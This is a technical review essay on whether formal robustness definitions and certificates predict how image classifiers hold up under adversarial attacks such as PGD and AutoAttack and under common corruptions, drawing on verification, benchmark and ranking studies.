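# Does a formal robustness definition predict how image classifiers withstand attacks and corruptions?

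## Formal definitions of robustness and the tests they are compared with

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "7", and returns the label with the highest score. In symbols, the network is a function F that turns an input x (a list of pixel values) into a list of scores F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and the predicted label is the position of the largest score. The scores vary continuously with the pixels, but the label stays the same until another score becomes the largest.

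In the early 2010s, researchers found that a very small change to an image is often enough to change a classifier's output. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) on a decade of work, traces the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by solving an optimisation problem to find a suitable small perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. These are images that a person cannot tell apart from ordinary ones but the network misclassifies.

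Two kinds of defence followed. The first, adversarial training, trains the network on images that an attack has perturbed. It works well in practice but comes with no guarantee, and many other defences that looked good against known attacks later failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones. The second kind aims for a guarantee. The network has to satisfy a mathematical condition on how its output may change near an input, and a computation confirms that it does. A network with such a proof might also do better in practice, against real attacks and against ordinary noise, blur and fog, but how reasonable it is to expect this depends first on what the condition is.

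### Perturbation balls

Defining "near an input" requires a measure of distance. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm it is the Euclidean distance between them. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) benchmarks training methods at typical ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

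The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms describe quite different threats. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. So a guarantee out to ℓ2 distance 0.5 does not cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. A guarantee for that ℓ∞ ball doesn't cover the ℓ2 ball either, because the ℓ2 ball includes images where one pixel value has moved by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. It is therefore a mistake to compare a certificate in one norm with an attack in the other.

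### Three definitions

Three conditions recur in the literature. Each refers to one input x and to every x′ in the ball of radius ε around it.

- Local robustness: the predicted label at x′ is the same as at x.
- Bounded output change: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ, for some fixed δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, for some fixed L.

The smallest L that satisfies the last condition is the network's local slope at x, also called its local Lipschitz constant. If the condition holds for every pair of inputs, L is a global Lipschitz constant.

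*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) matches these conditions to families of training methods. It pairs local robustness with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), bounded output change with adversarial training, and Lipschitz robustness with methods that limit the slope directly. The pairing for adversarial training is debatable, because adversarial training minimises the worst loss in the ball with respect to the correct label, and Mao and colleagues, among others, present it as a way to get local robustness.

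Some versions of the first definition require the label to stay the same, and others require it to stay correct. They differ only on images that the network already misclassifies. Brau and colleagues point out that, for such an image, a guarantee of the first kind shows only that the network keeps giving the same wrong label. Robust accuracy avoids the ambiguity by counting an image only if the network classifies it correctly and is locally robust at it.

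### Which condition implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies bounded output change with δ = L·ε, because every x′ in the ball is within ε of x, so the output changes by at most L·ε.

Bounded output change does not imply the Lipschitz condition. Take the function F(x′) = √|x′| of a single input number, with x = 0 and ε = 0.01. Within the ball, the output never changes by more than 0.1, so bounded output change holds with δ = 0.1. But the ratio of output change to input change is 100 at x′ = 0.0001 and 10,000 at x′ = 0.00000001. It grows without limit as x′ approaches 0, so no L is large enough. Feed-forward networks built from standard layers other than attention each have a finite Lipschitz constant, so this ratio is always bounded for them. Their output can still change very steeply over a very short distance, which satisfies bounded output change but breaks the Lipschitz condition for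 any L small enough to be useful.

Neither bounded output change nor local robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry handwritten digit to which a network gives a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small perturbation lowers that probability to 49%, the label flips to 9, which violates local robustness but satisfies bounded output change with δ at, say, 0.1. If the perturbation instead raises the probability to 91%, the label is still 7, so local robustness is satisfied, but the output has changed by more than δ.

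Casadio and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer conditions on the output. They argue that a small change should be able to alter the label of an ambiguous image, and that a sudden jump in confidence is a fault even when the label stays the same. They also concede that most image datasets assign each image one definite label, so it is usually sound to assume that no true class boundary passes through the ball. Attacks and accuracy figures measure only label changes, so a condition on the output has to be converted into one on the label before it can be compared with them.

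A fourth condition, strong classification robustness, requires the probability of the correct class to stay above a threshold η throughout the ball. This guarantees that the label stays correct when η is above one half, since no other class can then have a higher probability, but not when η is below one half.

### The margin certificate

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a correctly classified image, it is the gap between the top two scores, and the predicted label changes only if this gap falls to zero.

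Let i be the predicted class, j any rival, and L a Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. The difference Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x) is the dot product of the score list F(x) with a vector that has 1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between the two scores can therefore change by at most √2 times the change in the whole score list, which is itself at most L·‖x′ − x‖. So moving from x to x′ can shrink the margin by at most √2·L·‖x′ − x‖, and the label is safe as long as this is less than the margin. That gives a certified radius:

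radius = margin / (√2·L)

Brau and colleagues state the general version, in which √2 becomes a different power of 2 for other norms; for ℓ∞ the denominator becomes 2L. If L bounds the slope only within distance ε of x, the argument still works up to the smaller of ε and the radius in the formula.

If the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495. Multiplying every score the network produces by ten makes the top two scores 21 and 14, the margin 7, and L 10, so the radius is 7/14.14, which is still about 0.495. The radius has to stay the same because multiplying all scores by a positive constant never changes which one is largest, so the two networks give the same label to every image, even though their slopes differ by a factor of ten. The slope alone therefore provides no information about the label, and a training method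 that halves the slope may have only halved the scores.

The margin alone is no better a guide, because a network with a larger margin can change its prediction at a smaller distance. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For an ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-56, it was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For a network built to have L = 1, they could certify a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, roughly a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

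All this requires a known L. For a plain feed-forward network, one can compute an upper bound on L layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's operator norm, and the usual activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches them, so the product of the layers' norms bounds L for the whole network. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a tighter variant with a separate constant Lᵢⱼ for each pair of classes. It multiplies the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between rows i and j of the final matrix, and certifies the image at radius ε if Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x) exceeds ε·Lᵢⱼ for every rival j. For a network trained in the usual way, such products tend to be enormous and the certified radii tiny. Researchers therefore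 design networks with a small Lipschitz bound built in, then train them to have large margins.

### Verifiers

The margin certificate returns a radius. A verifier instead takes a network, an image and a fixed radius ε, and tries to prove that the label is constant on the ball of that radius around the image. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown".

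Complete verifiers can be very slow on large networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem they solve is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows explosively with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by overestimating the range of outputs the network can produce. They pass simple bounds on the neurons, such as an interval for each one, through the layers and check whether the correct class still scores highest in the worst case the bounds allow. The strongest current tools combine the two approaches in a scheme called branch and bound. They try the quick bounds first, and where those fail, they split the problem into smaller pieces on which the bounds are tighter. They repeat this until every piece has a proof, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

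*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading verification tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, came first. The tasks also suggest what scale remains difficult. The vision transformer benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team used models of two or three layers with three attention heads each and about 60% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. The radius was only 1/255, and tools had 100 seconds per image. Another task set includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel.

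### Attacks

An attack searches the ball for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it. It then computes how the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) changes with each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the closest point inside. It repeats this process tens or hundreds of times. For the ℓ∞ norm, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

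When PGD finds no adversarial example, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons for a poor search: a fixed step size and the usual choice of cross-entropy as the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to the probability the network gives to the classes it didn't choose. Scaling up the scores, as in the earlier multiply-by-ten example, can therefore shrink the gradient without changing the labels or the true robustness. With two classes and scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the losing class has a probability of about 0.33. With scores of 21 and 14, that falls to about 0.0009. With 2,100 and 1,400, it is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

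Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD achieved almost nothing against it. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work, and the apparent robustness fell. To fix this, they proposed a loss that divides the difference between the correct class's score and its best rival's by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so that any common factor cancels.

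Croce and Hein put this loss into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with the new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases; for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

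AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, uses it to measure robustness at several radii. But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack, and their caution was justified. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble sets of attacks and tried them on 45 leading defences. For 29 of the defences, this gave a stronger evaluation than the best previously known.

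### Bounds from both sides

For a given network, norm, radius and set of test images, the pieces fit together in one line:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

The true number of robust images lies between the number a sound verifier certifies and the number that survive an attack, because the verifier may miss some robust images and the attack may miss some that are not robust. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two methods also bound the worst loss in the ball, with the attack giving a lower bound and the verifier an upper bound. The paper adds that robustness to an attack is relative to that attack, whereas a certificate holds against every attack within the ball, including those not yet invented.

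How tightly the inequality bounds true robust accuracy depends heavily on the network. Mao and colleagues measured both bounds on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. For a network trained on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, certified accuracy was 64.41% and attacked accuracy was 67.69%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three points. For a network trained with PGD alone, certified accuracy was approximately zero and attacked accuracy was 72.41%, so its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 72.41%. The figure of approximately zero comes from a small trial in which the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A verifier that could handle a quarter of all images would fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time, so the figure is rough, though nobody who works with these networks would expect it to be far off.

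The inequality assumes that the certificate is sound, but the software that computes it is sometimes unsound. Tobler and colleagues found bugs in a published certifier of the margin type. They took an MNIST network with no robustness training and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The power method, a popular way of estimating a matrix norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early also makes the certified radius too large.

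Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. In rounded arithmetic, the order of operations can change the result: 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden switch that detects such differences and changes the network's behaviour, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. This attack requires control of the network. In an honestly trained network, rounding probably affects only images very close to the limit. Similarly, the organisers of the 2026 competition did not penalise a tool for reporting a counterexample that met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but they did not count that counterexample against another tool's proof.

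If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, there is an error in the code or the arithmetic, or the attack and the certification were set up differently. Attacking certified images is therefore a fairly good test of a certifier and takes little compute, even though in theory no attack should succeed.

### Robust without a certificate, and the reverse

Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. The PGD-trained network above is the obvious candidate, although its 72.41% is only an upper bound. Proof is difficult partly because a verifier's success depends on how the function is written as well as on the function itself. For example, 100x − 100x is always zero, but if x is between −0.1 and 0.1, interval bounds calculated separately for each term are −10 to 10,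 which gives a range of −20 to 20 for the result. The competition includes a set of tasks that exploit the same effect on real networks. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into one that gives the same output for every input but is harder to verify. This leaves the true robustness unchanged, but certified accuracy under a time limit can fall.

A classifier can be easy to certify and also easy to fool. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes, so certification is trivial. If those distances are tiny, the certified radii are correct but tiny, and the classifier is easy to fool. A network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust everywhere, at every radius, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% because only a tenth of the images are cats.

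A failed attack does not prove robustness either. The competition's SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid where PGD has difficulty finding them, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. Random sampling is even weaker evidence, because harmful directions are rare in thousands of dimensions and random sampling seldom finds them. When Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the ball instead of running an attack, their networks satisfied bounded output change at 100% of the points and strong classification robustness at more than 98%. They dropped the measure from their comparison because these figures were so flattering.

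### Common corruptions

Most of the errors that image classifiers make in practice are not caused by an adversary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests of robustness to non-adversarial damage. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. These tests average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to the network being tested, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case for that particular network within a small ball around each image.

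Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise a network's performance with the mean corruption error. They add up the network's errors over the five severities of each corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an old reference network, and average over the 15 types. AlexNet therefore scores 100. A second version, the relative mean corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images to measure how much performance deteriorates. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on the first, a clear improvement on AlexNet, but on the second the newer architectures were no better and if anything slightly worse. Their lower error on corrupted images reflected their lower error on images in general. Certified networks tend to have markedly lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, so the two measures may well lead to different conclusions about them too.

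*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a corruption benchmark for handwritten digits, with 15 corruptions selected from 31, including shifts, rotations, stripes and fog. None of these has to stay within a small ball around the original image. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is an ℓ∞ change of nearly 1. The largest radius in common use on MNIST is 0.3, and a certificate at that radius does not cover the shifted image.

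### Three separate questions

Asking whether a formal definition predicts robustness in practice runs together three questions with different kinds of answer.

One question is whether a network's certificate is consistent with the results of attacks on that same network. No attack can contradict a sound certificate, so the remaining uncertainties are how tight it is, meaning how much of the network's true robustness it captures, and whether the implementation is correct.

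Another question is whether training methods that achieve higher certified accuracy also achieve higher attacked accuracy. The inequality does not answer this. When Mao and colleagues measured both at radius 2/255, the network trained with PGD alone had higher attacked accuracy, while the one trained partly on interval bounds had much higher certified accuracy. Both results satisfy the inequality. Answering the question requires experiments that run the same attacks on both kinds of network.

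The last question is whether either kind of robustness carries over to changes outside the ball, and no theorem about the ball implies that it does. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) examined this for a broad range of common perturbations, whereas earlier work had covered only a few. Mu and Gilmer's results from the same year show that robustness does not always carry over. An ordinary network averaged 91.21% accuracy on MNIST-C, while three adversarially trained ones averaged between 78.86% and 81.14%. Adversarial training was, however, already known to help on CIFAR-10-C.

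## Ranking trained networks by a formal definition

If a formal measure predicts robustness, it should rank trained networks in roughly the same order as attacks or corruption tests do. This is a weaker requirement than certification, because an estimate is enough if it gets the order right.

In an early test, Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, 2019) defined a form of local slope, estimated it for five CIFAR-10 networks and compared the estimates with the networks' errors on corrupted images. The rankings by slope and by error looked similar, but most of that similarity has other plausible explanations. A much larger study in 2023 found only a modest relationship between local slope and accuracy under attack.

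### A slope measured only near the data

Lassance and colleagues objected that limiting a network's global Lipschitz constant can prevent it from fitting its training data. If a network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and two training images of different classes are 0.2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the output changes by 1 between them, so the constant must be at least 1/0.2 = 5. They counted the pairs of training images that rule out a given constant in this way, and concluded that forcing the constant below about 4 would stop the training error from reaching zero.

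This argument is weaker than it seems, because scaling the outputs down lowers the slope without changing any predicted label. A small constant therefore limits how closely the outputs can match the targets of 1 and 0, but it doesn't have to cause any wrong labels.

It is still reasonable to want a function that is gentle near the data and steep only between classes, and their definition expresses this. Write v for a perturbation. A network function F is α-robust over a set of inputs R, with radius r, if

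‖F(x + v) − F(x)‖ ≤ α·‖v‖ for every x in R and every v with ‖v‖ < r.

This is the Lipschitz robustness of the previous section, applied to every input in R at once. If R is the whole input space and r is infinite, α is a global Lipschitz constant. Lassance and colleagues instead took R to be the training images and r to be small. They called the smallest α that satisfies the definition at radius r α_lim(r), which is the largest local slope at any image in R. As r grows, α_lim(r) never decreases, because a larger ball around an image contains every smaller one.

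They illustrated the curve with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), taking R to be the two points −10 and 10. The sigmoid is almost flat near both points, so α_lim(r) is close to zero for small r. α_lim(r) climbs sharply around r = 10, where the balls reach the boundary between the two "classes" at 0. It then levels off at about 0.07, well below the sigmoid's steepest slope of 0.25, because the definition measures every ratio from −10 or 10 and the steep part is far from both.

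A nearest-neighbour classifier, the extreme case, gives each input the output of the closest training image, so its output jumps at the class boundaries and its global slope is infinite. But α_lim(r) is zero for every r up to half the distance between the two closest training images of different classes. The definition directly implies local robustness when α is zero but not when α is above zero, because the label then also depends on the margin.

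### From layers to the whole network

Measuring or controlling the slope of a deep network directly is hard, so Lassance and colleagues proved that the network's robustness can be derived from that of its layers. Suppose the first layer is α₁-robust at radius r, the second α₂-robust at radius α₁r, the third α₃-robust at radius α₁α₂r, and so on. Then the whole network is α-robust at radius r, where α is the product of all the layers' α values.

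The proof bounds the change in each layer's output in turn. If the input changes by less than r, the first layer's output changes by less than α₁r. The second layer's condition holds for changes of that size, so that layer's output changes by less than α₁α₂r, and the same argument applies to each later layer. For example, if α₁ = 0.5, α₂ = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the second layer's condition only has to hold for changes up to 0.05, and the two layers together have a slope of at most 0.4. The proposition assumes that no layer's α exceeds 1, but the proof doesn't use this assumption.

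A training method could therefore limit the slope across all the layers or mainly in a few. Lassance and colleagues suspected that focusing on a few layers would be too restrictive and could prevent training from converging. Either way, the product of the layers' slopes often overstates the network's slope, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most.

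### Four training methods

They used the definition to compare four existing methods.

- Parseval networks have a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards one that doesn't stretch distances. The penalty is very small and ignores batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, so it does not actually enforce a bound on the slope.
- L2-nonexpansive networks have the constraint built into their structure, so they cannot stretch ℓ2 distances anywhere. The method also limits how much the network shrinks distances, to keep different images apart.
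- Laplacian networks, an earlier proposal by three of the same researchers, have a penalty after each ReLU. It keeps the average distance between training images of different classes nearly constant from layer to layer.
- PGD adversarial training limits only the loss at attacked images, not the slope.

Parseval and L2-nonexpansive training target the definition's slope over the whole input space. Laplacian training acts approximately on the slope around the training images, and PGD training sets a radius but no slope.

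### The slope curves and the corruption errors

Lassance and colleagues estimated α_lim(r) on CIFAR-10 using 100 training images and 1,000 draws of Gaussian noise, measuring how far the output moved relative to the ℓ∞ size of the noise. All the curves rose and then levelled off. The plainly trained ("vanilla") network's curve levelled off first and at the highest value. The Parseval and Laplacian curves rose more slowly and ended lower. The L2-nonexpansive and PGD curves ended lowest; the L2-nonexpansive curve was almost flat throughout, while the PGD curve rose at around r = 0.3.

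They then measured each network's average error over the 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Relative error here is the rise in error from clean to corrupted images, as a percentage of the vanilla network's rise. The last column, calculated from the first two, is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error | Relative error | Accuracy kept |
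|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 11.9% | 31.6% | 100 | 78% |
| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% | 103 | 77% |
| Laplacian | 13.2% | 31.3% | 92 | 79% |
| PGD | 12.8% | 18.8% | 30 | 93% |
| L2-nonexpansive | 20.9% | 28.5% | 39 | 90% |
| "V PGD" | 5.0% | 24.4% | 98 | 80% |

The two networks with the lowest slopes have by far the lowest relative errors. Lassance and colleagues judged that PGD offered the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. From the shape of PGD's curve, they suggested that robustness improves when the function is smooth near class boundaries, so that α_lim(r) rises over the distances that typically separate classes and levels off at a low value.

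### How much the ranking shows

The text never explains the "V PGD" column, but it almost certainly refers to a vanilla version of the PGD network, with the same larger architecture trained without attacks. The name and the 5.0% clean error fit this reading, as does another row of the original table, which recalculates every relative error with this network as the baseline. Lassance and colleagues warn that their comparison is "not completely fair", because the PGD network has more layers and parameters than theirs and was trained with ordinary data augmentation.

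If that reading is right, V PGD is the proper baseline for the PGD network. PGD's corrupted error is 12.8 points lower than the vanilla network's but only 5.6 points lower than V PGD's. More than half of the apparent benefit was therefore available without adversarial training. The remaining 5.6 points are still a substantial gain, but they come with a 7.8-point increase in clean error.

The L2-nonexpansive network has a corrupted error of 28.5%, lower than the vanilla network's 31.6% but higher than the 24.4% of V PGD, which had no robustness training. V PGD would therefore be the better choice for noisy or blurred photographs. The L2-nonexpansive network has no residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), and the comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained version of it, so the effect of its training on corrupted error could be positive or negative.

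The L2-nonexpansive network's relative error of 39 looks much better because relative error subtracts clean error, and its clean error is the highest in the table. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would have a perfect relative error of zero. The network does deteriorate less than V PGD, keeping 90% of its clean accuracy where V PGD keeps 80%, so its result is not just an artefact of the subtraction. But its clean accuracy is so much lower that it still ends up less accurate than V PGD.

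Within the rest of the table, the slope predicts very little. The vanilla, Parseval and Laplacian networks have clearly different curves, but their corrupted errors are within 1.1 points of one another, and Parseval has a slightly worse relative error than vanilla despite its lower slope. The remaining contrast is between these three networks and the PGD and L2-nonexpansive networks, but the two groups differ in more than slope. Lassance and colleagues took the first group from their own earlier work and the second from two other papers.

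The slope estimates are also flawed because they rely on random noise, which can only give a lower bound on a maximum. In this many dimensions, the bound is very loose. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on all 3,072 pixel values. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation pushes every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. Under Gaussian noise they mostly cancel, and the largest slope found in 1,000 draws would be only about 2% of the true maximum. This shortfall could change the ranking, because there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every network. Adversarial training in particular flattens the worst directions, which random noise hardly ever samples.

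The slope also partly measures confidence, which can change without changing any predicted label. Lassance and colleagues give the vanilla network's near-certain outputs as one reason its curve is highest.

They also found that accuracy under Gaussian noise ranked the networks in the same order as the slope curves did. This adds little evidence, because they used Gaussian noise to estimate the slopes. The corruption benchmark is the more independent test, but its evidence comes from only two networks from other laboratories, one of which does worse than a plain baseline.

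### Training for one definition and testing another

Casadio and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched networks. They kept the architecture fixed, trained each network with an added loss penalty for violating one chosen definition, and tested it against that definition and the others. They used two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a ten-class set of German traffic signs, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The networks were tiny so that the verifier Marabou could handle them, and those used for the verified results had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons.

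The table gives the percentage of 200 test images on which each condition provably held. "Correct label" means the label stays correct throughout the ball, and "bounded output" means the scores change by at most 10.

| Trained for | Clothing: correct label | Clothing: bounded output | Signs: correct label | Signs: bounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
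| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bounded output change | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

On traffic signs, the Lipschitz-trained network satisfied bounded output change on 97% of the images but kept the correct label on only 4.5%. If each score may move by 10, the margin between two scores may shrink by 20, so the bound doesn't guarantee the label when the margin is below 20. A network can therefore satisfy a formal definition on almost every image and still have almost no provable robustness of the kind that attacks test.

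Training for Lipschitz robustness nevertheless worked best in every column. Casadio and colleagues attribute this to Lipschitz robustness being the stronger condition, and recommend training for a stronger property than the one to be verified. But their settings also favoured it. They set the Lipschitz constant to 10, which allows the output to change by 1 at the edge of a ball of radius 0.1, but they allowed the network trained for bounded output change a change of 10. The Lipschitz condition was therefore ten times stricter at the edge of the ball, and a fairer comparison would have limited the change there to 1 for both networks.

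The verifier did not prove the Lipschitz condition for any network on any image, even for networks trained to satisfy it. Casadio and colleagues say that verifying this condition is not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou, so the lack of proofs may partly reflect the verifier's limits.

Casadio and colleagues also ran PGD attacks on somewhat larger versions of the networks, with 100 hidden neurons, and counted an attack as successful if it broke the condition under test. Plain adversarial training, which has no formal condition in its loss, resisted attacks best when the condition was bounded output change or strong classification robustness. Lipschitz training came second. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean traffic signs, at 83.5% against 93.1% for the Lipschitz-trained network. The study did not verify the adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether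 a verifier would have ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

The rankings also depended on network size. Data augmentation made the small networks less robust than the baseline, but it helped an 18-layer convolutional network, though less than the other methods did.

### A test on 1,344 networks

Five or eight networks are too few to establish a correlation. Kim, Park and colleagues (*Fantastic Robustness Measures*, 2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They attacked every network with ten steps of PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and calculated many measures that other researchers had proposed as signs of robustness.

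They also used PGD to compute their version of the local slope. For each training image, they searched the ball for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged the results. This still gives a lower bound, but a much tighter one than random noise does.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. The correlation between local slope and attacked accuracy on test images was −0.40. Ignoring ties, the network with the lower slope had the higher attacked accuracy in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation averaged −0.45 within a single training method, so the result doesn't come only from mixing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones.

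A 70% success rate is useful for spotting a tendency in a large collection of networks but not much help in choosing between two particular ones. A linear regression that included the slope explained only 16% of the variation in attacked accuracy. The correlation also varied widely with the training set-up, and Kim and colleagues warn against calling one network better than another because it scores better on some measure.

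The product of the layers' norms did much worse, with a correlation of −0.15, partly because such products depend heavily on the number and size of the layers. But even among networks with the same architecture, the average correlation was only −0.06. This product is the easiest quantity to certify with, but it was almost useless for ranking networks not trained to keep it small.

The best-performing measures included the average margin on attacked training images, at 0.60. This is unsurprising because the measure uses a network's performance under attack on one set of images to predict its performance under the same attack on another. The slope result has a milder form of this problem because PGD supplied both the slope estimates and the accuracy figures. A network whose gradients cause PGD to miss successful attacks would seem to have a low slope and a high attacked accuracy, and would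 strengthen the correlation without being robust. Running AutoAttack on everything would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. In a check on 30 public networks, AutoAttack and PGD gave closely related gaps between training and test robustness, with two exceptions.

Kim and colleagues mainly studied which measures predict that gap, which they calculated by subtracting accuracy on attacked test images from accuracy on attacked training images. Networks with lower slopes tended to have slightly larger gaps (a correlation of −0.23), but the correlation was near zero (0.04) among networks that resisted attacks reasonably well on their training images. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites their results on margin and smoothness as a sign that a reliable metric is hard to find.

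This does not show that smoother networks are less robust, because a network with a larger gap can be more robust. For example, a network with 100% attacked accuracy in training and 50% in testing has a gap of 50 points, but it is far more robust than a network that fails under every attack on both training and test images, which has a gap of zero.

There is also a theoretical reason why a low slope can go with a large gap. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves for squared loss that the gap in loss is at least σ² − (√T + Lρ)², where σ² is the unavoidable noise in the labels, T the clean training loss, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the radius. With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04 and ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.16 for L = 1 and zero for L = 3. A low slope keeps the attacked training loss close to the clean training loss, which overfitting has made small, but it cannot push the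 test loss below the noise.

Measures of ordinary generalisation have similar weaknesses. *Position* (2025) points out that modest changes to a deep network's size, optimiser or stopping rule barely affect its test performance, and argues that a good measure should be just as stable. It recommends that researchers check their measures for this stability before relying on them. Local slope would be an obvious candidate for this check.

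### Certified slopes beside attack results

Estimates of the slope from noise and attacks are both too low. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, instead calculate a proven upper bound, working through the network one layer at a time. Their method uses the size of the ball to bound the values each neuron can receive, and then bounds how steep the neuron's activation function can be over that range. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input stays positive throughout the ball has a slope of 1, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0. The method then solves a small optimisation problem for each layer, so computation time grows only in proportion to the network's depth.

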